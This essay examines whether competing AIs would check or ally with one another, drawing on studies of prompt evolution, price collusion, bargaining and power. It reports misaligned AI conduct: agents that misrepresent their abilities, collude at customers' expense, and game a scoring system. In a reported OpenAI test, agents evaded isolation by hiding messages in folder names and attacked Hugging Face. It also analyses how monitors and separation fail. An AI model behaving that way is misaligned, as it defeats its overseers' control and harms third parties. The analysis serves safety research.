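Selection can do harm without making anything selfish. Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao titled their 2026 *Philosophy of Science* article *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. For example, a harmful trait can spread because it accompanies a profitable one, as happened in an experiment reported in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026).

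Each run began with 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent did a calculation with five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

In one market, agents lost 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, they lost nothing for mistakes but paid 1 unit for each token they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation", and gave the new prompt to a replacement. In a third condition, without money, they replaced two randomly chosen agents each round with altered copies of other randomly chosen agents. They ran each condition ten times.

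| | Fines for errors | Charges for tokens | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Average share of the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

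In the market with fines, an agent needed to be right 80% of the time to break even. At the starting accuracy of 37%, it lost an average of 215 units a round, and at that rate it would go bankrupt in about five rounds. The surviving prompts included instructions to work step by step and check calculations. In the market that charged for tokens, an agent broke even at 100 tokens, and the prompts that spread contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator". The model needs to write out its working to get these sums right, so agents that wrote less made more mistakes.

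The agents couldn't have planned this, because they weren't told how the market paid, had no memory and received no feedback. Boudry and Friederich could fairly call it domestication, since people set the payment rules, but nobody wanted a calculator that gives the wrong answer nine times out of ten.

Accuracy also rose in the condition without selection, to 67%, perhaps because Claude tends to add careful instructions when it rewrites a prompt. With only ten runs the rise could be chance, but if it is real, about half of the improvement in the market with fines might have happened without selection, and comparing that market only with its own starting point would overstate the effect of competition. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy ended 57 percentage points below the level without selection, so the effect of selection looks larger when measured against that level than against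 the market's starting point.

Both markets left fewer of the 20 founding lineages than random replacement alone, which left 6.7. The market that charged for tokens left only 1.3, with almost the same number of replacements. The market with fines left 5.1, but it replaced agents at little more than a third of the random rate, so each replacement removed more lineages on average.

However, the two markets led to different behavior. Every run in the market with fines ended with higher accuracy than any run in the other market. Because the markets had different rules, a group that mixed their final agents would look varied, and someone could easily mistake that variety for evidence that competition preserves differences.

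This experiment varied only the agents' prompts, not their final goals. But the lineages suggest how competition could remove a goal by accident. Suppose ten of the founders also had the goal of making paperclips, the other ten had the goal of proving the Riemann hypothesis, and neither goal affected their arithmetic. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, all the final agents descended from a single founder. Those agents would probably share that founder's goal, and the other goal would be gone.

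The two office assistants kept their different goals under competition because they did the filing equally well. If founders differ in skill for reasons unrelated to their goals, competition can eliminate one of the goals anyway. Repeating the competition would show whether a goal itself was an advantage. If the paperclip goal won nearly every time, it probably helped, but if each goal won about half the time, the winning goal spread only because it was paired with a good prompt.

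Real customers would probably notice a calculator that is usually wrong. Pilgrim and colleagues expect such agents to do badly where somebody checks the work, but they point out that in some fields nobody does or can. The final averages give a rough idea of how much checking is enough. A silent agent writes 160 tokens and is wrong 90% of the time, while a careful one writes 443 and is wrong 6% of the time. If the market charged for tokens and also fined errors, the careful agent would do better once

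0.90F − 0.06F > 443 − 160

where F is the average penalty per error. That gives F > 337. With a fine of 500, customers would have to catch just over two-thirds of the errors. If they caught only half, the average penalty would be 250, and competition would still favor the silent agents.

Pilgrim and colleagues chose a task with a known link between writing more and being right, and they adjusted the settings in a pilot study. The experiment therefore shows that selection can work this way, but not how often it does. They also used only one model. A model with a weaker link between length and accuracy might have produced short answers that were correct.

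### When users copy what works

Earlier work suggests that the choice of model can matter a great deal. In a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, agents played a game in which they could donate to one another. After each of ten generations, the more successful half survived and advised new agents, which then wrote their own strategies. Cooperation increased among agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those using GPT-4o, and didn't reliably increase among those using Gemini 1.5.

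The same selection rule therefore had different results with different models. But the study didn't test the models without selection, so the changes may have come partly from how each model tends to rewrite strategies. Unlike the agents doing arithmetic, these agents also knew the rules of the game, so they could plan.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let different companies' models compete in the same population. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games. Half of the requests used words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial" (the Collective attitude), and half used words such as "selfish" or "opportunistic". The models described each strategy in words and then turned it into a program, which produced 9,216 programs that could play repeatedly without further calls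 to a model.

In the public goods game, each player has 1 unit per round to keep or contribute. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all players, whether they contributed or not. If everyone contributes, each player gets 2, and if nobody does, each gets 1. In a group of four, a contributor gets back 0.50 of its own unit and loses 0.50. In a group of 64, it gets back only about 0.03 and loses about 0.97.

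To profile behavior, the researchers ran each program through every possible history of a seven-round game with three opponents. A program sees only how many opponents cooperated in each earlier round, from none to three, which gives 5,461 situations. Averaged over all of them, the programs contributed this often in the public goods game:

| Model | Collective strategies | Selfish strategies |
|---|---|---|
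| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 9% |

For Claude and GPT, changing the instruction made far more difference than changing the company. Each model's selfish strategies also resembled one another more than its collective strategies did. So if competition favors selfish instructions in this game, it reduces behavioral diversity even when all three models stay in use.

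The averages in the table make the models' selfish strategies look nearly the same because three-quarters of the 5,461 situations occur in the last round, which has the most possible histories. In every earlier round, Gemini's selfish strategies contributed far more than the other models' did, and a group made up entirely of Gemini's selfish strategies still did well.

The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. After playing several games, each user looked at one random other user and might copy that user's model and attitude. The chance of copying was 50% if the two had done equally well and 73% if the other user had done better by the largest margin the rules allowed. A few users also changed at random. Each simulation repeated this process 2,000 times, and the researchers ran 100 simulations for each game and group size.

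The other two games pose similar problems. In one, the group gets a benefit only if at least half its members contribute to preventing a disaster. In the other, players harvest a shared resource that can run out. The table gives the share of users with a Collective attitude at the end and the group's total payoff, scaled from 0% (the worst possible) to 100% (the best).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Payoff, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Payoff, groups of 64 |
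|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups help because some happen to contain only Collective users, who then do so well that others copy them. If half of all users are Collective, one in 16 groups of four will contain only Collective users. For groups of 64, the chance is only 1 in 2⁶⁴.

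These users are like Boudry's uncoordinated breeders. Each made an understandable choice, but in large groups about 90% ended up giving selfish instructions in two of the three games. Having many breeders didn't keep behavior varied, because users copied whatever scored well, and the same instructions scored well for everyone.

Different companies' models did best in different games and group sizes. GPT-5.4 Mini had 73% of users in the public goods game with groups of 64 but only 18% with groups of four. In the shared-resource game with groups of four, Gemini had 84%. Someone who tested only one of these setups could easily mistake its winner for the model that competition favors in general.

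The simulation leaves out things that help people cooperate, such as reputation and communication, as well as brand loyalty and the cost of switching. Changing how strongly users responded to success changed the numbers, but larger groups still carried more risk. As in the arithmetic markets, the models' own final goals never changed; selection acted on the users' choices of model and instruction.

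Competition can also shape the models themselves. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, Batu El and James Zou found in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) that models trained to compete for an audience's approval also behaved more harmfully in other ways. In a 2026 study by Zonghao Ying and colleagues, agents that competed for contracts and rewrote their own instructions learned to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. Because these agents changed themselves, deception could have spread without anyone removing the honest agents.

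### Anthropic's pause pledge

Like an animal breeder, an AI developer can keep dangerous systems from spreading only if it is willing to stop producing them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

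Competition is clearly part of the explanation, because the new policy makes a pause depend on how close the rivals are. But a company might also abandon a pledge because it found "adequate safeguards" too hard to define or changed its mind about the risk. If competition were the main cause, other developers in close races should drop similar pledges, and a developer with a secure lead should be more likely to keep one.

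Even then, Anthropic would be more like the planning AIs in Shulman's reply than the travelers stranded by selection in Alchian's example, because it stayed in business and changed its own policy. The difference affects what people can do about such a change. Unlike a bankrupt company, one that dropped a pledge because it expected to fall behind might restore it if its rivals made the same pledge and outsiders could check that they kept it.

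If every developer adopted the new condition, at most one would pause at a time, because only one can have a significant lead over all the others. In a close race none would pause, even if they all thought their latest models were unsafe.

### Signs that people have lost control of selection

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say that regulators can't act on it without measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine the whole system around a model as well as the model itself. Four checks could form part of one:

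| What to check | People control selection | People may have lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Where copies run | Each copy has an owner who approved it | Copies run on computers whose owners never agreed |
| What happens after a withdrawal | The withdrawn version disappears | Altered versions of it keep appearing |
| How well repeated clean-ups work | Each removes about the same share of copies | Each removes a smaller share than the last |
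| Which traits spread | Someone chose to reward them | They spread although nobody rewards them |

An AI's escape doesn't by itself show that selection is acting on it. One reader of Boudry's second essay argued that the distinction between domesticated and feral AI no longer held once OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in was a serious loss of control, but selection also requires heredity and differences in success. In the AI Security Institute's tests, later agents reused what an earlier one had left behind, which is a simple kind of inheritance, although the institute could still end the tests.

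The third check is easy to misread. Suppose 1,000 unauthorized copies are running and a clean-up removes 90% of them. The survivors multiply until there are 1,000 again, and the next two clean-ups remove 70% and then 40%. The copies may be evolving ways to avoid removal, like resistant bacteria. Or the first clean-up may have dealt with the computers that were easiest to reach, and the survivors spread only to harder ones. Comparing the survivors with the original version would help to tell which happened, because they haven't evolved if their code, prompts and stored notes are all unchanged.

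The last check can give a false alarm, because a trait can spread under human control without anyone rewarding it, as low accuracy did in the market that charged for tokens. Changing the reward helps tell the two cases apart. If fines for errors in that market became high enough, careful agents should take over again within a few dozen rounds, provided that some careful prompts remained or new ones appeared. If people change what they pay for and the unwanted trait keeps spreading, something other than their payments probably determines which AIs multiply.

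## Telling whether AIs with unlike goals would be rivals or allies

Two AIs can be rivals because their goals require the same resources, as when the paperclip AI and the Riemann AI both want all the electricity in a region. Rivals can still join forces against somebody else, so their rivalry may not keep AIs in balance. The European empires fought one another for centuries but still agreed on how to divide much of Africa.

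### Power when other agents can respond

Turner and colleagues defined power for one agent acting alone. When there are several agents, how well one can do also depends on the others. In 2021 Jacob Stavrianos, in a project that Turner mentored, extended the definition to games in which each player receives a goal at random and all players then act at once. Player i's power is

POWERᵢ = E[ max over actions a of uᵢ(a) ]

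Here uᵢ(a) is the player's expected reward from action a, given its goal and the other players' strategies. E is the average over the goals the player might have.

Suppose the paperclip AI connects to one of two power lines while the Riemann AI blocks one. The paperclip AI gets all the electricity if it picks the open line. Otherwise, the Riemann AI gets it all. The electricity is worth 1 to either AI, whatever it plans to build. If both always choose the north line, the paperclip AI gets nothing, but it could get everything by switching to the south line, so its power is 1. The Riemann AI already gets everything, so its power is also 1, and the total is 2. If both choose at random, neither can expect more than 1/2, and the total falls to 1.

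In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same amount. Stavrianos proved that the players' total power in any such game is at least that amount, and equals it only when no player could do better by changing its strategy. Two beginners at chess can both have the power to win, because each makes mistakes the other could exploit. As players improve, those opportunities disappear, and one player can gain power only if another loses it.

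The theorem assumes that the players are completely opposed, so it can't show that AIs with unrelated goals would be too. Stavrianos suspected that total power is highest when all players have the same goal, and left the cases between these two extremes for later work.

### Goals that are unrelated but not opposed

In 2022 Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, studied those cases by simulation. He placed two agents on a grid of nine squares, one representing a person and the other a powerful AI. They could share a square, so there were 81 joint positions. He represented each goal by giving every joint position a random value between 0 and 1.

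The human agent first learned the best strategy for its goal while the AI moved at random. Harris then froze that strategy and let the AI learn the best response to it, after which the human agent's strategy was no longer the best one. He repeated this for many pairs of goals and calculated how well each agent could expect to do from each joint position.

Harris compared two correlations. The first, between the agents' goals, measured how similarly they valued the same positions. The second, between their powers, measured whether positions that were good for one agent's prospects were also good for the other's.

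| Correlation between goals | Correlation between powers |
|---|---|
| 1 (identical goals) | 1 |
| About 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 (unrelated goals) | About −0.5 |

When the goals were identical, the human agent did slightly better with the AI in the center and itself in a corner (0.921) than with the positions reversed (0.914), so it gained more from the AI's freedom to move than from its own. When the goals were unrelated, the human agent did worst where the AI had the most options. Harris calls this misalignment by default, because the agents' interests conflicted even though nobody had given them opposing goals. The figure of 0.2 depends on how he constructed the partly related goals. He drew identical goals some of the time and unrelated ones the rest of the time.

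The agents got in each other's way, even though they couldn't block each other, because each one's goal depended on the combination of their positions. An AI that moved to a square it liked could spoil the combination the human agent wanted. If each agent had cared only about its own square, neither's position would have affected the other's power, and the correlation would have been 0. Anyone judging whether two AIs would be rivals or allies therefore needs to know whether one AI's actions change anything the other cares about or needs. Two AIs with separate supplies and goals that concern different places may have no conflict.

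Harris points out that a high correlation between goals can also be misleading. Suppose a person and an AI rank 101 outcomes in the same order, except that the person's worst outcome is the AI's favorite. The correlation is still 0.94, but an AI free to choose would pick the outcome the person likes least. Comparing the top of each ranking would reveal the problem.

Two agents with identical goals may still become rivals if they can't see each other's goals. One reader asked Harris about two agents that both want to build the same house. Each might gather resources in case the other fails to build it properly, and they might end up fighting over those resources. Harris acknowledged that his model does little to answer this question. He also said that his definition isn't much use for two roughly equal opponents, because in it only one agent adapts to the other. For two AIs of similar ability,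 it helps to look at what they could offer each other.

### A bargain over steel and computers

Suppose the paperclip AI and the Riemann AI each own five units of steel and five of computing power. The paperclip AI values a unit of steel at 3 and a unit of computing power at 1, while the Riemann AI values steel at 1 and computing power at 3. Each AI values its own holdings at 5 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 20. If the paperclip AI trades all its computing power for all the Riemann AI's steel, each will value its new holdings at 10 × 3 = 30.

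Two paperclip AIs couldn't both gain from a swap, because whatever one gained, the other would lose. In this case, more similar goals leave less room for a deal.

Trade also makes war less attractive. If a war destroys a fifth of everything and the winner takes the rest, winning is worth 0.8 × 40 = 32. An AI whose holdings are worth 20 gains on average from starting a war if its chance of winning is above 62.5%. Once it can get 30 by trading, its chance must be above about 94%.

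The bargain can still fail if each AI is 95% sure that it would win a war, because each then expects 30.4 from fighting. Their trade creates only 60 in total, so no division gives both of them that much, and they fight even though at least one is badly mistaken. A judge who can question the AIs separately should check whether their stated chances of winning add up to more than 100%. A deal may also fail because neither AI trusts the other to deliver, or because one expects to become much stronger by waiting.

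Two AIs that both want only one resource, such as electricity, can't gain by trading, but they may still prefer sharing it to fighting over it. An even split of ten units gives each AI five, while an evenly matched war that destroys a fifth of the electricity gives each an average of four.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* considers bargains among many powerful people with different values. Suppose each person values a unit of money spent on a personal project at 1 and a unit spent on a shared project at m. If N people all put their money into the shared project, each gets N × m for every unit they each contribute, so the deal is worthwhile if N is at least 1/m. For example, ten people who value the shared project at only 0.11 would each get 1.1 instead of 1.

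Smaller deals can prevent the larger one. If the ten people form five pairs, and each pair has a project that both members value at 0.8, a pair can get 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 per unit on its own and has no reason to join the wider deal. Similarly, AIs that all care a little about people might fund human welfare together, or they might get more from deals with a few similar AIs.

Forethought also warns that adding more kinds of people increases the chance of including someone dangerous. If one person in 10,000 would destroy most of what the others value, a group of 100 has a 1% chance of including at least one such person, and a group of 10,000 has a 63% chance. This matters only if a single actor could do that much damage, which Forethought considers rather unlikely. Forethought estimates that the best number of powerful people is between 10,000 and a million, but describes the guesses behind this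 estimate as very uncertain.

### Checks and balances among AIs

*Gaming the Future*, a book from the Foresight Institute, predicts that creating many different AIs would reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. It also predicts that institutions such as property rights would encourage AIs to deal with one another, and with people, by voluntary agreement.

Yudkowsky rejects this. He expects sufficiently capable AIs to avoid wasteful conflicts by agreeing on terms that give each at least as much as it could win by fighting. They would then behave toward people as a single agent, and their different goals would not protect anyone outside the agreement.

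Unlike goals made peace between the AIs more valuable in the bargain over steel and computers, and they might also make it more valuable for the AIs to rob people together. Suppose people own another ten units of steel and ten of computing power, which the two AIs can take only by acting together. The paperclip AI would take the steel and the Riemann AI the computing power, and each would gain 30. Two paperclip AIs would have to share the steel and would gain only 20 each.

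People could try to break up the alliance by rewarding an AI that reports the plan. If the plan has a 50% chance of success, and each AI gains 30 from success and loses 10 from failure, joining is worth (30 − 10)/2, or 10, on average. An AI should then report the plan for any reward above 10, provided it trusts people to deliver it and doesn't expect its partner to retaliate. If the plan were certain to succeed, the reward would have to be above 30.

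Wei Dai, a programmer known for early work on digital money, has argued that AIs may be able to coordinate much more easily than people can, for example by merging their goals. The two AIs might replace themselves with one that gives equal weight to both goals. It would use all the steel for paperclips and all the computing power for the proof, as in the trade, and no second AI would be left to break the deal. Under Bostrom's definition, such a merger could turn a multipolar world into a singleton without a war.

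Choosing the weights could be difficult. If the merged AI had only electricity to allocate, and each unit was equally useful for either goal, weights of 0.51 and 0.49 would send every unit to the goal with the larger weight. The AI whose goal had the smaller weight wouldn't agree to that, so the agreement would have to guarantee it a specific share.

The blogger Peter McCluskey expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two positions. He thinks Foresight's comparison overlooks that the US constitution works because politicians have a limited ability to collude. AIs will probably find it easier to cooperate with one another than with people. He compares people to cats, which are good at getting individual humans to feed them but have no say when vets and owners cooperate to spay them.

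He also doubts that AIs could merge as neatly as Yudkowsky's argument suggests. An AI's values may not exist as a formula that others can read, and an AI might lie about which code it is running. Evolution selected people for their ability to understand one another, but developers may emphasize that skill less in AIs. McCluskey therefore thinks close coordination is unlikely while AIs are at roughly human level, but he can't say how long it would be delayed or how much the delay would help.

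Foresight objects that a single shared goal would recreate the failures of Soviet central planning. McCluskey replies that a shared goal doesn't require central control. Companies that pay employees in shares bring everyone's goals closer together, and can then, if anything, give employees more freedom in how they work. Allied AIs could likewise pursue one agreed goal with many different strategies. An observer could easily mistake this variety for a balance of power.

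To prevent collusion, in which agents coordinate against the interests of those they are meant to serve or check, McCluskey draws on the ideas of the engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler recommends having several different AIs propose answers and others criticize those answers. He also recommends that each AI have no memory of earlier tasks and know only what its own task requires. McCluskey estimates a 50% chance that these ideas would provide enough time to find a more stable solution with the help of advanced AI.

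The critics need to be independent. If ten independent critics each have a 30% chance of exposing a dishonest answer, at least one will expose it 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). But if all ten share a reason to stay silent in a fifth of cases, the rate falls to 78%. Today's models share errors, so critics from different developers may be less independent than they look.

### How AI sellers keep prices high

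Markets can be used to test whether competing AIs will cooperate at someone else's expense. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without communicating. Each seller wants the others' customers, but all the sellers gain if none of them cuts prices, and customers pay more.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market with four sellers, each of which pays 1 to make a unit of its product. If they compete, the price settles at about 1.33 and each earns 0.08 per round. If all four charge the monopoly price of about 2.05, each earns 0.20. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others keep charging the monopoly price earns 0.34.

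Whether the cut is worthwhile depends on what follows. Suppose the other sellers respond by competing forever, so the seller that cut its price earns 0.34 once and 0.08 in every later round. If its discount factor is δ, keeping the high price is better when

0.20 / (1 − δ) > 0.34 + 0.08δ / (1 − δ)

which requires δ above about 0.54. A seller with a discount factor of 0.9 will cooperate and one with 0.5 won't, and a single impatient seller can end the arrangement for everyone.

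Most experiments have used copies of the same model. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyzes two sellers that rely on the same pre-trained model.

In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), two sellers followed the same strategic advice, which another AI rewrote after each round of trials to improve it. The rewriting AI was told not to use the advice for secret messages. After three rewrites, total profit had barely changed, but prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to the monopoly level. The sellers behaved similarly in markets they hadn't seen before. Since both sellers followed the same advice, the study shows how well similar AIs can learn to cooperate but provides little evidence about unlike ones.

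Communication makes collusion easier. The experiment in *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* let three buyers and three sellers exchange messages during an eight-round auction. The instructions explained how to send a message and said agents could stay silent, but the agents still formed cartels.

### Which differences break up collusion

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied one difference between sellers at a time. The sellers ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and each seller's prompt set how far ahead it should maximize its profit.

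| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two short-sighted | About 0% |
| Two patient, one with less market data | 7% |
| Two patient, one a smaller model | 21% |
| One patient, one using a simpler learning algorithm that keeps adapting | 8% |

Of these differences, a difference in patience is the closest to a difference in final goals, because it changes what the seller is trying to achieve. It cut the price increase by more than half. A difference in model size had almost no effect on the final price, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed, so someone who bought one of each for variety would have gained very little.

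Adding more sellers didn't help steadily either. Three patient sellers raised prices by 36%, four by 11% and five by 3%.

Lee mixed cheap models from different developers, each set to the least reasoning it allowed. All the sellers had the same instruction to maximize their own long-run profit, and they couldn't communicate. Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. In the table, 0% means sellers earned the competitive profit and 100% means they earned the monopoly profit.

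| Sellers | Expected from the models' separate markets | Result when mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 76% | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 48% | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 52% | 33% |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 29% | 35% |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 32% | −4% |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 4% | −11% |
| One of each | 40% | 2% |

Mixing two developers' models sometimes made collusion worse. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00, and Gemini and Claude both mostly stopped changing their prices after about 30 rounds. A market with two Gemini sellers therefore tended to settle at a high price. When DeepSeek charged slightly less than Gemini, Gemini usually let it keep the extra customers. Their interests still conflicted, but customers gained little from this.

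The market with one model from each developer was much more competitive, which is the best evidence here that variety can help. However, none of the seven differences in the table remained statistically significant on Lee's main test after correcting for multiple comparisons, though the market with all four models passed a secondary test. That market also included a GPT seller, and GPT kept changing its prices in every combination, so the result may be due as much to GPT as to variety.

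Four GPT sellers earned less than the competitive profit because their prices drifted up to an average of 2.62, well above the monopoly price, and customers bought less. Someone who looked only at profits would have mistaken this for fierce competition, so checking prices is important too.

*Institutional AI* (2026) used a different market, in which pairs of companies chose how much to produce. According to Lee, pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Telling the models not to collude didn't reduce collusion, but an outside enforcement system did.

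These experiments vary the models far more than the goals. Every seller's goal was profit, so the experiments don't show what an AI that makes paperclips and an AI that works on the Riemann hypothesis would do. But they show that AIs competing for the same customers can still cooperate at those customers' expense, and that averaging the results for each model alone doesn't give the result for a mixed group.

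### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case of AI agents working together against their operators' wishes happened in July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test. OpenAI had given the agents separate tasks and meant to keep them apart. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an internal system for installing software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 eventually took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

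Many of the agents believed their tasks were impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scoring system. They shared tools, divided the work and gave one another assignments. One agent issued about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. The attack grew out of this effort.

Some agents even gave up their own chance of success. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes an agent that wrote "We should obey collective" and hesitated before apparently agreeing to an experiment that would make it fail its own task. An agent that cared only about its own score should have refused, unless it expected something in return. The agents may have treated the group's success as part of their goal, or imitated the cooperative behavior around them.

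The attack provides little evidence about AIs with unlike goals. All the agents ran on OpenAI models, most of them on the same unreleased research model. The Indian Express' *How did OpenAI’s agent swarm hack Hugging Face?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the malicious activity. The agents also had similar tasks and faced the same obstacle. The difference between 1,200 and 700 doesn't show that 500 agents objected, since some may never have received a relevant assignment.

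It is much stronger evidence about the safeguards Drexler recommends. Separating agents and limiting their memory works only if they can't leave notes for one another. After OpenAI found and removed one message system, the agents built another by hiding messages in folder names. Anyone judging whether AIs would be rivals or allies should therefore test whether information can pass between supposedly separate AIs, including through tools not meant for communication.

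The investigation also depended on one AI checking others. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Mother Jones reports that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, because people couldn't have read all the records in the time available. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any.

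Using a second developer's model to analyze the same records would have been a useful check. To find out whether variety prevents alliances, researchers could go further and recreate the test in a sealed network. They could give some agents a theorem to prove and others deliveries to arrange, and have another AI monitor them and report any unauthorized messages. They would vary whether the monitor came from the same developer as the agents and whether joining them would help it with its own task. If a monitor from another developer reported more often, but stopped reporting when it could gain from joining the agents, variety would have helped only when the monitor had nothing to gain.

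## Judging whether one AI could outgrow the others

AIs that want to stop one another need the strength to do it. If one AI becomes stronger than all its rivals combined, whether they would oppose or bargain with it matters much less, and the outcome depends mostly on that AI's own goals.

### How a temporary lead could become permanent

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An AI with this advantage could turn a multipolar world into a singleton. It would often have reason to, because a rival that caught up might interfere with its plans.

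Bostrom gives an example in which a fairly short lead is enough for one AI to outgrow the others. A project starts with human-level AI and takes nine months to reach the crossover point, after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. It reaches strong superintelligence three months later. If a rival follows the same path six months behind, the leader becomes superintelligent three months before the rival reaches its crossover point.

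A leader with such an advantage may not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't conquer the world. An AI that values going along with others might also hold back, as in the cost test. But anyone who counts on that restraint is relying on the leader's goals rather than on variety among AIs.

### What a lead in time is worth

People usually describe a lead in months. To turn months into a difference in capability, divide the lead by the time capability takes to double and raise 2 to that power:

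ratio of capabilities = 2^(lead / doubling time)

The table counts four weeks to a month.

| Lead | Doubling every four months | Doubling every month | Doubling every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 8 times | About 4,000 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 16 times | About 66,000 times |
| 7 months | 3.4 times | 128 times | About 270 million times |

So a three-month lead could mean close competition or complete dominance, depending on the speed of progress.

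The formula assumes that both AIs follow the same path at the same steady speed. If so, the ratio never changes. It grows if progress speeds up and shrinks if progress slows. The formula also leaves out copying, which can shorten the lead.

Capability also differs from power. An AI that can do tasks eight times as long doesn't necessarily control eight times as many factories. A rival with half the leader's capability might run ten times as many copies because it has more chips. The largest numbers in the table are suspect because 28 doublings in a row would probably run into a shortage of chips, electricity or time for experiments.

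### How far ahead the leaders are now

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led this index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead then changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. After GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 held the lead longest, for just over three months.

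These figures measure how long each model led, not by how much, so a one-point lead held for seven weeks counts the same as a ten-point lead held for just as long. They also count by model rather than by company, so some of the changes may be one model overtaking another from the same company.

Measurements of how far others trail the leader are more useful here. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

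If capability doubles every four months, lags of four to seven months leave the leader with two to three times its rivals' capability. But the lags are uncertain. Open models trail closed ones by an average of 8 points on the index. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, and at that rate 8 points take 6.4 months to gain, not four. Progress may have been faster than average lately, or the two averages may differ because scores rise in jumps. The difference between the two lags matters little while progress is slow. If capability doubled every month, though, the leader would be 16 times as capable as its rivals with a four-month lag and 84 times as capable with a 6.4-month lag.

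The index also can't include models that Epoch AI has no way to test. A developer could keep its strongest model private and use it for research, which is how a runaway lead might begin. Anyone using public scores to judge the balance of power therefore needs separate evidence about unreleased models. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, so one government might be able to make the leading companies work together. The 17 changes of leader therefore don't establish how many independent powers there are.

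### Attacking before a rival can defend itself

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask when the first powerful AI could permanently disable the second. They compare three lengths of time: how long the leader needs to prepare an attack, how long the rival needs to prepare a defense, and how far the rival lags behind. The leader can win if

attack time < lag + defense time

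In one of their examples, the leader's attack takes about 30 days to prepare, the rival's defense takes about three, and the rival is about 15 days behind. The rival's defense is ready around day 18, well before the attack. Allowing for a few days' uncertainty in each figure, the leader has about a 0.3% chance of winning. If the rival were 60 days behind, its defense wouldn't be ready until around day 63, and the leader would almost certainly win.

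The leader wins if its attack takes less time than the lag and the defense combined, so comparing the times in pairs isn't enough. If an attack takes ten days, the lag is six days and a defense takes five, the attack takes longer than either the lag or the defense. The leader still wins, because the defense isn't ready until day 11.

The time an AI takes to become powerful doesn't appear in the inequality because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume it is the same for both AIs, so it cancels out. In their model, it makes no difference whether progress speeds up toward the end, as it does in Bostrom's example. This result also depends on assuming that timing alone decides whether an attack works. They acknowledge that the pattern of progress does matter if a more capable attacker is more likely to succeed against the same defense.

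Whether the leader will attack depends on more than whether it can win. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also consider the AIs' beliefs and values, which leads to much the same comparison as the cost test. A failed attack might bring retaliation or an end to trade. An AI that doesn't know whether it is the leader has more reason to defend itself, because if it prepares an attack instead and turns out to be behind, it will be defenseless when the real leader strikes.

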